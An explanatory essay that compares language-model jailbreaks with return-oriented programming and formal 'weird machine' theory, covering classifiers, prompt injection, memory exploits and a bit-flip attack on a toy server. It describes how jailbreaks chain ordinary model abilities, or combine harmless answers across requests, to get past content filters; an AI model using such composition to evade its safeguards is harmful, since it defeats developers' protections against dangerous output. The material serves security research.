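# Jailbreaks as Programs for an Unintended Machine Inside a Language Model

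## Jailbreaks, safeguards and attacks that reuse a program's own code

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers have responded with better training, filters and monitoring, but users have kept finding new jailbreaks. Computer security has an older problem that looks similar. Attackers who break into a program often add no code of their own and instead arrange fragments of its existing code into a computation that its programmers never planned. Security researchers call the resulting computer a "weird machine". One proposal is that jailbreaks work the same way, with a model's ordinary abilities in place of the code fragments.

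### How text reaches a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so the model runs about once for each token in its answer.

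A chat user sees only a question and an answer, but the model usually receives more text than that. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a financial assistant. The developer's system prompt, a standing instruction, tells the model to be a helpful financial assistant and to keep its answers short. The model then receives the user's questions about a company's income, its own earlier replies, and documents about the company's results that a search tool has fetched. The system prompt and all of this text form a single sequence of tokens. Marker tokens may show where one part ends and another begins, and developers can train a model to give the system prompt more weight than a fetched document. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training.

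Instructions and data therefore share one channel, and NIST says this underlies many of the security weaknesses in applications built on language models. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

### Refusal training, classifiers and monitoring

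In pre-training, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and picks up some abilities its developer wants and some it does not. Further training then shapes how the model responds. People write good answers for it to imitate, or compare pairs of answers so that the developer can reward the kind they prefer. Refusal training, which is part of this later stage, teaches the model to decline certain requests. It changes what the model tends to do but can leave the underlying knowledge intact. NIST describes attackers who try to recover or re-enable harmful capabilities that this training has curbed.

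Because refusal training sometimes fails, several developers add classifiers. A classifier can be a separate model that judges whether text is allowed, or a probe, which is a small detector that reads the main model's internal activations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair built at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generated many examples of each kind, and the team varied them using translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaking techniques. The team trained the classifiers on these examples and a pool of ordinary harmless text.

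One classifier checks the user's input before the model answers. The other checks the answer as the model produces it. After each token, this output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, written p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ), where y = 1 means "harmful" and t₁ to tₖ are the tokens produced so far. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The output classifier doesn't have access to the question, so it could miss a harmful answer that looks innocent on its own. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code or to disguise the output so that it makes sense only alongside the input.

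In a test with a reward of up to $15,000, outsiders spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours attacking a model guarded by an early version of the classifiers. None of them got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, but it also refused far too many harmless requests. With a later version, the model refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. This version raised the refusal rate on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

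Setting the threshold means choosing which mistakes to accept. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that a small misjudgment is unlikely to let a dangerous request through. The company also checks accounts and their histories for patterns of misuse after the fact, which is a safeguard even though it does not need to stop any particular answer.

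### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, though people often use the two terms interchangeably (Willison, 2024). In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the model's safeguards. In prompt injection, a third party plants text in a web page, email or other document, and the model wrongly follows it as an instruction. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has combined trusted and untrusted text.

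David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows this as a command, although the recruiter wanted the CV treated as data. The request itself need not be forbidden, since recruiters approve candidates all the time, but the candidate had no right to instruct the model. In a jailbreak, the user does have that right, and the problem is what the model produces.

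The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are still used inconsistently. NIST uses the narrower term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks through outside documents and allows that a prompt injection may carry a jailbreak. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, uses "prompt injection" for both jailbreaks and attacks through outside documents. Its main claim, which also covers both, is that vendors can block a particular technique once somebody discovers it but cannot rule out the whole class with current models.

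Jailbreaks also differ in how many harmful requests they work on. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a given domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. In effect, it gives the user a version of the model without safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for only a few requests. The difference matters because someone without training who wanted to carry out a long and dangerous technical process would need help at many steps and could not tell right answers from wrong ones. A jailbreak that worked only once, or unreliably, would not get that person through the process.

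The distinction became the subject of a public dispute in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak, and the company later reported that weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote on June 26 that the jailbreak's severity was still contested. There was no agreed scale for measuring it. Anthropic later published a draft scale that measures a jailbreak's breadth, how much capability it adds, how easily someone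 can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it.

### From buffer overflows to return-oriented programming

Computers also mix data and instructions in memory. Both are stored as patterns of bits, and nothing in a pattern marks it as a number, a name or a machine instruction. A pattern becomes an instruction when the processor fetches it as one, using the address held in a register called the instruction pointer.

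When one function in a program calls another, many machines store the address where the processor should resume afterwards in an area of memory called the stack. The stack also holds the called function's working data, which may include a buffer, a fixed space for something like a name typed by a user. If the program copies the name into the buffer without checking its length, a name that is too long overwrites the memory beyond the buffer, possibly including the return address. If that happens, the processor jumps to the altered address when the function finishes, so the user's input determines what the machine does next.

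In *Return-Oriented Programming*, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues divide such an attack into two tasks. The attacker must divert the program from its normal course, then give it something else to run. In the classic attack, the overflow did both, because the long input contained the attacker's own machine code and the new return address pointed to it.

To stop injected code from running, defenders used a rule called W⊕X ("write xor execute"), under which a program can write to a region of memory or run code from it, but not both. An attacker can still put bytes on the stack, but the processor won't run them. Intel and AMD changed their processors to support the rule, and Windows, Linux, Mac OS X and OpenBSD adopted it.

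Code already in the program still had to be runnable. In 1997 a researcher using the name Solar Designer showed that an overflow could redirect a program into the standard C library, a collection of common functions that almost every Unix program loads. Others soon chained several library functions together. Defenders knew about these attacks but deployed W⊕X anyway. Roemer and colleagues suggest that people may have thought such chains could only run straight through from start to finish, or that removing the most useful functions from the library would weaken the attacker.

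Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, showed that the attacker does not need to call any functions. The method uses snippets of existing code, typically two to five instructions long, that end in a "return" instruction. Return makes the processor read an address from the top of the stack, jump to it and move the stack pointer to the next entry. An attacker who controls the stack can fill it with the snippets' addresses, so that each snippet starts the next when it ends.

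```
Ordinary program
  instruction pointer --> instruction 1, instruction 2, instruction 3 ...

Return-oriented program
  stack pointer --> address of A --> existing snippet A, return
                    address of B --> existing snippet B, return
                    address of C --> existing snippet C, return
```

The stack pointer now determines which instructions run next, as the instruction pointer normally would, and the list of addresses is the program. Security researchers commonly call each reusable snippet a gadget. Roemer and colleagues use the word slightly differently, to mean the group of stack entries that runs one or more snippets to perform a single operation, such as loading a value from memory. A snippet is harmless in its original place, where it might be the last few instructions of a function that formats dates.

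An attacker with enough gadgets can compute anything an ordinary program can, a property called Turing completeness. Shacham proved this for the common x86 processor, where instructions vary in length and a jump into the middle of one yields a different instruction that no programmer wrote. A follow-up showed that the attack does not need such jumps by building a Turing-complete set of gadgets from Sun's C library on SPARC processors, whose fixed-length instructions do not allow them. The library contained more than 4,000 places where a useful snippet might end. Roemer and colleagues conjectured that any sufficiently large body of code would contain the material for similar gadgets, and later work extended the attack to several other processors, including ARM and PowerPC.

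They acknowledged that earlier attackers had already reused code. On most computers, attackers need only a short chain of reused code to switch off the memory protection, after which they can run injected code. Full computation without injected code mattered in practice only on devices where nobody could switch the protection off, such as the early iPhone and one model of voting machine. It mattered more widely because it disproved the assumption behind W⊕X that keeping out malicious code would keep out malicious computation.

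### What control-flow integrity added

Some defences against return-oriented programming looked for its use of return instructions, but attackers then found a variant that used none. Control-flow integrity, which researchers had proposed shortly before Shacham's paper, instead allows only the jumps between pieces of code that the program was designed to make. A tool works these out in advance, and checks added to the program block any others while it runs. This breaks a chain of gadgets because, even if each gadget is valid code, the program was not designed to jump from one to the next.

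Roemer and colleagues say such systems provably protect against the hijacking of control flow, with a runtime overhead that many applications could probably tolerate. The proof covers only jumps, so it does not rule out attacks that do damage by changing data while every jump stays on the permitted list. The method also needs this list, which for ordinary software can be derived from the source code.

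### Is a jailbreak a program?

*Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, traces one long history of data mistaken for code, from buffer overflows through return-oriented programming to prompt injection. David C warns against relying too heavily on this comparison. Databases and processors handle data and instructions differently, so engineers can enforce the boundary between them, but a language model has no such boundary.

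A chatbot's user is supposed to give instructions, so a jailbreak need not disguise a command as data, and the boundary between code and data may be the wrong place to look for an explanation. Return-oriented programming is a closer analogy because it works even when that boundary holds. The processor runs only instructions that were already in the program, never bytes the attacker wrote. A language model similarly has many existing abilities, such as translating, summarising, playing a role or following a made-up rule, and each is harmless in its usual context. A jailbreak may be a program written in these abilities, with the prompt serving as the attacker's stack.

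If jailbreaks reuse a model's abilities as these attacks reuse a program's code, blocking one prompt would remove one program but leave the abilities needed to build others. A more capable model would give attackers more abilities to combine, though it might also be better at recognising what they were building. Defenders would have to restrict how abilities combine, as control-flow integrity restricts a program's jumps to a permitted list, and they would need some equivalent list of permitted combinations. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled* (2025) argues that decades of work on securing C and C++ against memory errors had little success, and that the best remedy was to write in other languages that avoid the whole class of error. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for a language model, since users value being able to instruct it in plain English.

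## What a weird machine is, defined exactly

Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, first used the term "weird machine" in a 2009 talk, according to his web page *What are Weird Machines?*. Security researchers then used it loosely for years to mean whatever an attacker's input seemed to program inside a broken system. In that sense, almost any surprising behaviour of a language model would qualify, so the comparison with jailbreaks would mean very little. An exact definition followed in 2017. It sets several requirements that a jailbreak may or may not meet, so the comparison can be tested.

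### Exploits as proofs

An exploit is an input, or a series of inputs, that uses a flaw in a system to break its security. Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011), in *Exploit Programming*, argue that it is also something like a mathematical result, because it disproves the owners' belief that the system cannot carry out a certain computation, such as giving a stranger full control. The proof is constructive, meaning that it produces the thing whose existence it asserts, since anyone who doubts it can run the exploit. Bratus and colleagues see exploits as the counterpart of correctness proofs for software, which establish that a program does what its specification says. An exploit establishes that the real system can do more than its owners thought.

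An old hoax illustrates the point. In the days of plain-text email, worried users forwarded warnings about a message that would harm the computer of anyone who read it. Experts laughed, and they were right at the time, because plain text could not take over a mail program. A few years later, Microsoft promoted email that could contain web formatting and executable code. The machine processing the messages had changed, and advice not to open messages from strangers became sensible.

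To build an exploit, an attacker looks for places where input can alter the system's internal state, reduces these effects to dependable building blocks, and combines the blocks into a program. Bratus and colleagues call the blocks "weird instructions". One example comes from the allocator, the component that hands out blocks of memory to a running program and takes them back. Some allocators keep the free blocks in a linked list, where each record holds the address of the next, and store these addresses beside the program's data. If an overflow overwrites the addresses, the allocator's routine bookkeeping later copies a value the attacker chose to a location the attacker chose. This gives the attacker an instruction that writes to memory. Exploit writers found it so useful that they gave it an abbreviation, as processor designers do for official instructions.

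### The intended machine and the software that imitates it

Bratus and colleagues described weird machines without defining them formally. Thomas Dullien, a security researcher also known as Halvar Flake, supplied the formal definition in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). He started from the problem that nobody can define a flaw without specifying what the flawless version would have done.

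Dullien describes the flawless version of a program as a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed set of states. Each input moves it to a next state and may produce an output. Formally, it has seven parts: a set of states Q, a starting state, a set of final states, a set of inputs Σ, a set of outputs Δ, a rule δ: Q × Σ → Q that gives the next state, and a rule σ: Q × Σ → Δ that gives the output. Any real program fits this description because a real computer has finite memory, although the number of states may be enormous and nobody may ever have written them down. Dullien calls this machine, which has no bugs by definition, the intended finite-state machine, or intended machine.

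The programmer has only a general-purpose computer, so they write software that makes it behave like the intended machine. Dullien calls this software an emulator, possibly a faulty one.

The paper's running example is a small server that stores secrets. A user sends it two 32-bit numbers, a password and a secret. If no stored pair has that password, the server stores the new pair. Otherwise, it outputs the secret already stored with that password and deletes the stored pair. The server can hold 5,000 pairs, and it returns an error if either number is zero or if there is no room. The intended machine has one waiting state for each possible collection of stored pairs.

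### Sane, transitory and weird states

The computer that runs the server has 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each. Its state is the contents of all the cells, the program, and the program line that runs next. Dullien sorts these states by how they relate to the intended machine.

A sane state represents a state of the intended machine. Several sane states can represent the same one, because a collection of pairs has no order but the computer has to store the pairs in some order. Dullien writes this relation as a partial function α from the computer's states to the intended machine's states. The sane states are those for which α is defined.

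A transitory state occurs partway through an intended step. Storing a password and its secret takes several instructions, and for a moment the memory holds the new password but not yet the new secret. The intended machine has no matching state. The transitory state is harmless because the computer will reach the correct sane state whatever further input arrives, and will output nothing before then.

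All remaining states are weird. The three sets do not overlap, and together they cover everything the computer can do:

Q_cpu = Q_sane ∪ Q_trans ∪ Q_weird

Programming mistakes, such as buffer overflows, are probably the most common way into a weird state. A weird state can also arise when faulty hardware flips a bit in memory or a disk returns a damaged copy of the program.

A computer in a weird state usually carries on as before. When the next input arrives, it runs the same routine for storing or retrieving a pair that it would run in a sane state. The programmer wrote that routine for sane states, and on a weird state it usually produces another weird state. Dullien defines the weird machine as the computing device that arises when the emulated transitions of the intended machine operate on weird states. It too has seven parts:

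(Q_weird, q_init, Q_sane ∪ Q_trans, Σ′, Δ′, δ′, σ′)

Here q_init is the weird state where the attacker starts. The weird machine stops when the computer returns to a sane or transitory state, because the software then emulates the intended machine again. The last four parts are the weird machine's own inputs, outputs and rules.

Dullien regards the input to this machine as a program, which from the attacker's side runs on the contents of memory as its data. Programmers normally think of the code and the contents of memory as the program, and of the user's input as data. The two views are mathematically equivalent, and in normal operation the choice between them doesn't matter in practice, because input can lead only to states that the designer allowed for. But once the computer is in a weird state, the attacker can use input to steer it through states that nobody planned.

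Nobody designed the instructions of this machine either. Each input triggers some routine, and what the routine does to a weird state depends on the intended machine, how the programmer implemented it, and the particular weird state. Dullien calls this an emergent instruction set. The instructions are often awkward to use, and the attacker has to work out what they do while building the attack.

Exploitation then has three steps. The attacker brings the computer into a suitable sane state (setup), moves it into a weird state (instantiation), and sends inputs that drive the weird machine (programming) until it violates a security property of the intended machine. A security property is a statement about the intended machine's states, inputs and outputs that its specification marks as important for security. An attacker who only makes the server print nonsense has programmed a weird machine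 without exploiting the server.

### The security game

The server's security property is that a user must know or guess a password to obtain the secret stored under it. To make this exact, Dullien borrows a method from cryptography and describes a game:

1. The attacker writes an attack program, or several with a probability for each.
2. The defender picks a password and a secret at random from all 32-bit numbers.
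3. The attack program exchanges some number of messages with the server, n_setup.
4. The defender stores the password and secret on the server.
5. The attack program exchanges a further n_exploit messages with the server.

The server is secure if the attacker does no better than guessing:

P[the secret appears in the server's output] ≤ (n_setup + n_exploit) / 2³²

There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers, so an attacker who sends 4,300 messages should have at most about a one-in-a-million chance.

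Dullien then lets the attacker pause the computer once, at any point during the last step, flip a single bit anywhere in memory outside the first seven cells, and resume it. Those seven cells stand for the processor's registers, which attackers usually cannot corrupt. Few real attackers have this much freedom, but Dullien chose a strong attacker because a program that withstands it also withstands weaker ones.

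### One flipped bit in a linked list

Dullien wrote two versions of the server for the same intended machine. One version keeps its pairs in linked lists. Each record takes up three cells, which hold the password, the secret and the address of the next record. One list holds the records in use and another holds the free ones. Programmers often choose such lists for speed, because the server can take the first free record without searching.

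To prepare the attack, the attacker stores three pairs and waits for the defender to store theirs. The attacker then retrieves two of the three and stores two new pairs, which land in the freed records. All of these are ordinary requests, and the server is still in a sane state. The relevant part of memory now looks like this, with p for a password, s for a secret, n for the address of the next record, and d for the defender:

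```
Cell                    3    4    5     6    7    8     9   10   11
Contents                p3   s3   n3    p4   s4   n4    pd   sd   nd

Records as intended    [p3   s3   n3]  [p4   s4   n4]  [pd   sd   nd]
Record after the flip                       [s4   n4    pd]
```

The address n3 is 6, where the next record begins. In binary 6 is 110, so flipping the last bit turns it into 111, or 7. The server now starts reading the next record one cell too late, so it reads the attacker's secret s4 as a password, the address n4 as a secret, and the defender's password as the address of another record.

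The attacker sends s4 as a password. The server finds a match, outputs n4 and releases the record. To release a record, it writes the address of the first free record, which is 12, into the record's third cell. That cell holds the defender's password, so the defender's password is now 12. The attacker sends 12 and receives the defender's secret.

After the flip, the attack needed only two messages, both ordinary requests to retrieve a pair. The routine that releases a record works correctly in its normal setting, but here it replaced a password the attacker did not know with one the attacker already knew.

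### The same flip in a flat array

The other version stores each pair in two neighbouring cells and searches from the beginning every time. It is slower, but it keeps no addresses among the stored pairs. Dullien proves that the flip is almost worthless against it by showing that an attacker without the flip could achieve the same things. The proof rests on a list of what a single flip can do to the stored pairs:

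| Effect of the flip | Resulting state | What an attacker without the flip can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Alters a stored password | Sane | Retrieve the secret and store it under the altered password. An attacker who does not know the original password does not know the altered one either. |
| Alters a stored secret | Sane | Retrieve the secret and store the altered one under the same password. |
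| Turns a password into zero, which marks the slot as empty | Sane | Retrieve the pair, which deletes it. |
| Makes two stored passwords identical | Weird | Keep one of the two secrets under a password that nobody else uses, and fetch both in the same order. |
| Turns a stored secret into zero | Weird | Send an invalid pair, to which the server also answers zero. |

The weird states on this list don't help an attacker. With two identical passwords in memory, for example, the server works normally until someone retrieves one of the pairs, which returns it to a sane state. The slides for an earlier talk, *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (Dullien, 2016), also cover a flip in an empty slot. An attacker can make the server output a zero if the flip hits the password cell, but if it hits the secret cell, the server still treats the slot as empty and later overwrites it. Dullien calls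 this weird behaviour that violates no security property.

Imitating a flip can take extra messages. The server puts a new pair in the first empty slot, so an attacker who wants the altered pair in one particular slot may have to fill up to 4,999 earlier slots with dummy pairs and clear them again afterwards. That takes 9,998 messages, which Dullien rounds up to 10,000. An attacker with n messages and one flip therefore has no better chance than an attacker with n + 10,000 messages and no flip:

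P[the secret appears in the server's output] ≤ (n + 10,000) / 2³²

The flip adds at most about one chance in 430,000. Dullien describes this as an advantage of less than one bit, meaning it less than doubles the attacker's chances. This follows only for attacks of more than 10,000 messages. For shorter attacks, the bound allows more than a doubling, but the total chance stays below one in 200,000.

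### Judging whether software is exploitable

Both versions implement the same intended machine and face the same attacker, so the difference must lie in how they represent the data. The linked list stores memory addresses, and a wrong address changes how the server interprets the neighbouring cells. Dullien suggests in his slides that a linked list near the flipped bit may be enough for "anything can happen", if the attacker can make the program add and remove records. In the paper, he also expects more complex software to produce more powerful weird machines, since the intended machine's transitions become the attacker's instructions. He offers this as an intuition and says that how the programmer implements the transitions matters just as much.

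Experts have often been wrong about which flaws attackers can use. Dullien gives examples from the Sendmail mail server, the Apache web server, and memory chips that flip bits at random. In each case, much of the field believed the flaw was useless to attackers until somebody exploited it. To rule out an exploit, a defender has to show that no program for the weird machine does any damage. This is hard because the machine's instructions are known only from experiment and the attacker can often choose among many starting states. Such a proof is possible for the flat-array server because it is only 45 lines long. Even there, Dullien states the list of possible flips without proof and leaves readers to check it against the code.

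The flat-array result also shows the difference between correctness and unexploitability. Software is provably correct if no input can take it into a weird state. It is unexploitable by a particular attacker if every weird state that attacker can reach leads back to a harmless sane state. A linked-list server with no programming errors would be correct, but an attacker could still get its secret by flipping one bit. The flat-array server is safe against one flip, but the proof does not cover an attacker who can flip several.

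Neither version ever made a jump that its programmer had not planned. The linked-list server therefore had perfect control-flow integrity, but the attacker still obtained the secret. Dullien suggests that attackers like to hijack a program's jumps because they can then program the processor, whose instructions are well documented, instead of the weird machine, which is hard to program. Blocking this route makes their work harder, but according to Dullien, perfect control-flow integrity obviously prevents only calls to the operating system outside the program's normal sequence. For the same reason, Dullien prefers defences that detect weird states and stop the program over those that break one way of programming the weird machine.

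### Why Turing-completeness is the wrong test

Security researchers have often demonstrated the power of an attack technique by proving it Turing-complete, as Shacham did for return-oriented programming. Dullien considers this a misuse of the term. A developer could deliberately build a service that runs a two-counter machine, which holds two numbers and can raise, lower and test them. With numbers of unlimited size, this machine is Turing-complete, but people using it would not violate any security property. By contrast, the attack on the linked-list server took two messages after the flip and computed almost nothing, but it broke the server's only security property.

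Dullien's test is whether the attacker can violate a security property. A proof of Turing-completeness is useful if the computation can work on arbitrary memory, because the attacker could then reach any state and violate any security property.

Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019), in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, agree that attackers want to write attacks easily and efficiently and do not care about Turing-completeness for its own sake. Paykin and colleagues endorse Bratus and Anna Shubina's suggestion to ask whether attackers can build a large attack from smaller ones that are easier to understand. If they can, the flaw is especially dangerous, because they can program new attacks instead of crafting each one by hand. This question applies to jailbreaks more readily than Turing-completeness does, since someone who wants forbidden information from a chatbot does not need a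 general-purpose computer.

### Two objections to the definition

Paykin and colleagues also object that Dullien's definition depends on weird states, so it misses attacks that move a system from one sane state to another by a route the designer never intended. For example, an attacker might change the entry in memory that records whether a user is an administrator. A state in which that user is an administrator is sane, but nobody authorised the change. Dullien's own proof has to handle such moves, because three of the five flips in the table lead from one sane state to another.

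The definition can also be too broad. The standard for the C programming language leaves the effect of some operations undefined, and programmers sometimes use these operations reliably and harmlessly. Such a program can pass through states that have no counterpart in the intended machine and still behave as intended. Paykin and colleagues argue that a state with the same behaviour as an intended state should not count as weird.

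Their alternative compares behaviour and ignores states. It starts from a program in a high-level programming language, whose rules protect the programmer from many mistakes, and the low-level version that a compiler produces from it. If V is the original program and V↓ the compiled one, then low-level surroundings A are an exploit of V when no high-level surroundings C could have produced matching behaviour:

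¬∃C : B(C[V]) ↦ B(A[V↓])

B stands for behaviour, and ↦ links behaviour in the high-level language to its low-level equivalent. The weird machine is the set of all behaviours that exploits can cause. One of the paper's examples is a program that asks for a user's number and displays that user's record. In the high-level language, the input has to be a whole number. The compiled version pastes whatever the user types into a database query, so a user can type a condition that makes the database return every record. That input is an exploit because no whole number could have the same effect.

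This definition replaces the intended machine, which may exist only in a programmer's head, with a program that somebody has written. But it also treats everything in that program as intended. Paykin and colleagues acknowledge that a program which always stores its users' passwords in readable form counts as unexploitable under their definition. Under Dullien's definition, such a program can count as insecure, but only if somebody has written a specification that says passwords must stay secret.

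### Language-theoretic security

Bratus also helped develop language-theoretic security, or LangSec, a hypothesis about where weird machines come from. People sometimes conflate the two ideas. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), point out that an exploit arrives as input, so the program's input-handling code either contains the flaw or lets the attack through to a flaw further inside. They propose that designers treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language with an exact grammar. The parser, the code that reads the input, should accept everything in this language and reject everything else.

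How hard this is depends on the language. A finite-state machine can recognise the simplest languages. Languages with nested structures, such as brackets within brackets, need more memory. For the most powerful languages, the validity of an input is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can determine it correctly in every case. Sassaman and colleagues predict that nobody can secure a system in practice if its inputs are too complex to parse simply. They advise designers to use the weakest input language that works, because an attacker may be able to use any computing power the parser has. *The Tower of Babel*, LangSec's short position statement, presents this approach as the only way to build trustworthy software that accepts untrusted input.

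LangSec also explains some failures that occur when two programs interpret the same input differently. Researchers found that if a website's security certificate listed several names, the OpenSSL library reported only the first, while the Firefox browser accepted all of them. One program could therefore approve a certificate for an attacker's own site that another program would accept as a bank's.

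Dullien's definition does not mention parsers, and the secret-keeping server shows that a weird machine can arise without a parsing error. The server's input language is about as simple as possible, since every message is a pair of 32-bit numbers. The server reads each message correctly, but an attacker can still exploit the linked-list version by flipping a bit elsewhere in memory. Sassaman and colleagues accept that a correct parser gives attackers less to work with but cannot make a system unexploitable. Their advice to keep input languages simple is of little use for a chatbot, which has to accept plain English.

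### Unintended computation without a fault

Researchers have applied the term "weird machine" beyond corrupted memory. Bratus's page lists work on internet routers whose ordinary configuration rules can act as logic circuits. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) uses the term for an attack that bypasses authentication through the order in which messages and events arrive. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) extends it to processing stages that are each correct but form a weird machine when chained.

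Parasitic computing, an idea from 2001, marks one limit of Dullien's narrower definition. It relies on the checksum, a number sent with each internet message so that the receiving computer can detect damage in transit. The receiver adds up the contents of the message and silently discards it if the result disagrees with the checksum. The sender can use this addition to test possible answers to a logic puzzle, by writing one candidate answer into each message and choosing the checksum so that only a correct answer will pass. A web server discards the wrong answers. When it receives a correct one, it sends back an error message because it cannot make sense of the contents as a request for a web page, and the sender learns from this reply that the answer was right.

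The inventors tried this on a puzzle with 16 yes-or-no variables, which has 65,536 possible answers, using web servers in North America, Europe and Asia without their owners' knowledge. The method had no practical value, because sending a message took far more computing than the addition saved. Lost or damaged messages also caused some correct answers to be missed, at rates from about 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 17,000. But the owners could not block the method without disabling checks that the servers needed for ordinary communication.

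Every server in this experiment worked as its designers intended. It checked each message, discarded those that failed and answered the rest, so it never entered a weird state. By Dullien's definition there was no weird machine and no exploit, although strangers had used the servers for a computation their owners never agreed to. Paykin and colleagues' definition gives the same result, because the servers did only what their programs, as written, allowed.

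A jailbreak prompt also flips no bits and overwrites no addresses in a language model. The trained network performs the same kind of calculation on it as on any other prompt. If the intended machine is that network, a jailbreak resembles parasitic computing, and Dullien's definition does not cover it. The definition can apply only if the intended machine is something else that the network imitates imperfectly, such as an assistant that always declines certain requests.

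## How the parts of an exploit correspond to the parts of a prompt

Some researchers have compared jailbreaks with return-oriented programming without using Dullien's definition. For each part of a return-oriented attack, such as the gadgets or the stack, they look for something in a language model that does the same job. Some of these matches are close, but others fail because a model's abilities are unreliable, have no clear boundaries, and are the reason people use the product.

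### Two versions of the comparison

Kang, Li and colleagues made the comparison in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (February 2023). They observed that models become more like ordinary computer programs as they get better at following instructions. They wrote that such models have several "gadgets" that a user can chain together, and named four: joining pieces of text (concatenation), storing text under a name (variable assignment), following steps in order, and choosing the next step according to a condition (branching).

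Kang and colleagues demonstrated the first three abilities with a single harmless prompt. They assigned "Write a Twitter thread" to b and "on inflation" to a, then asked ChatGPT to write down b + a and answer the result. ChatGPT wrote out the joined sentence, then the thread. Another prompt showed that it could branch. They concluded that models can emulate complex computation, and they used these abilities to get past OpenAI's content filters at the time. *PRISM* (2025) draws the same analogy for models that process images as well as text.

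Nathaniel Oh, who looks for security flaws in compiled software, proposes a different correspondence in *Activation-Oriented Programming* (2026). Oh compares a classifier that judges each request separately to non-executable memory, because both stop a direct attack but neither checks what an attacker can build from permitted pieces. In this version, a gadget is a harmless request and its answer, and the attacker combines the answers.

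In the inflation example, the model combined the pieces while processing one input, which is composition within a prompt. In Oh's version, the user combines harmless answers outside the model, which is composition across requests. Someone could also make an inflation thread this way, by asking for three facts in three separate conversations and pasting the answers together.

The table compares a return-oriented attack with composition within a prompt, where one input drives the whole process.

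| Part of the attack | Counterpart in a jailbreak | Where the match holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadget | An existing ability, such as joining text | It is harmless in normal use, and attackers can chain it with others | It has no fixed start, end or effect, and developers want people to use it |
| Instruction pointer | The text so far, from which the model computes what comes next | The attacker's input affects the next step | There is no single value to overwrite, and the user has a right to steer |
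| Stack | The prompt | One input holds both the program and its data | The model uses the whole prompt at once and tolerates rewording |
| Payload | The forbidden request | Safeguards would probably block it if it arrived directly | The model has to work out what the user wants |
| Memory protection | A classifier | It can pass every piece and miss the combination | It estimates meaning, makes mistakes and can read the whole prompt |
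| Crash | A refusal or a useless answer | The attack has failed | The model keeps running, and failure can look like success |

### Gadgets

A gadget in machine code has a fixed place in the program and always has the same effect if the processor starts in the same state, so attackers can search a library for gadgets and list them. Nobody can list a model's abilities this way, and a prompt cannot specify a place in the network where concatenation happens. Kang and colleagues' four gadgets are descriptions of what ChatGPT did. Another researcher might count "write down b + a" as one ability, or split it into looking up two names, joining the texts and copying out the result.

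Abilities are also less reliable than machine instructions. Software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. If a prompt chains ten steps that each work 95% of the time, and failures are independent, all ten work only about 60% of the time. Some software exploits are unreliable too, for example because the layout of memory changes between runs, but their individual gadgets are reliable. Developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but the effect of an instruction still depends on its wording and the text around it.

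An attacker can retry after a failure, so an unreliable chain may be good enough for a narrow jailbreak. Unreliability is a bigger obstacle to a universal jailbreak.

The most important difference is that the gadgets in a prompt are normal uses of the model. Nobody wrote the snippets in a return-oriented attack to run on their own, but OpenAI trained ChatGPT to follow instructions, such as a request to join two pieces of text. Control-flow integrity can reject a jump between two gadgets regardless of the attacker's goal, because the program never needs that jump. With a prompt, the steps that lead to a thread on inflation could also lead to something forbidden, so a defender has to consider what the steps produce.

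### The instruction pointer and the stack

A return-oriented attack begins by diverting the program from its normal course, but a jailbreak has no such step. The network's layers run in the same order for every token, whatever the prompt contains, and the user doesn't need to seize control of a chatbot that already takes instructions from users. Prompt injection is a better match on this point, because text from a web page takes over the user's role of giving instructions.

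Something still has to determine the order of the steps, and in the inflation example the model's own output helped do this. ChatGPT first wrote out the joined sentence, which then became part of the text from which it computed its next tokens. The sentence therefore served as both a stored result and the next instruction. The model also used the rest of the prompt, so its next step did not depend on a single value, as it would with an instruction pointer.

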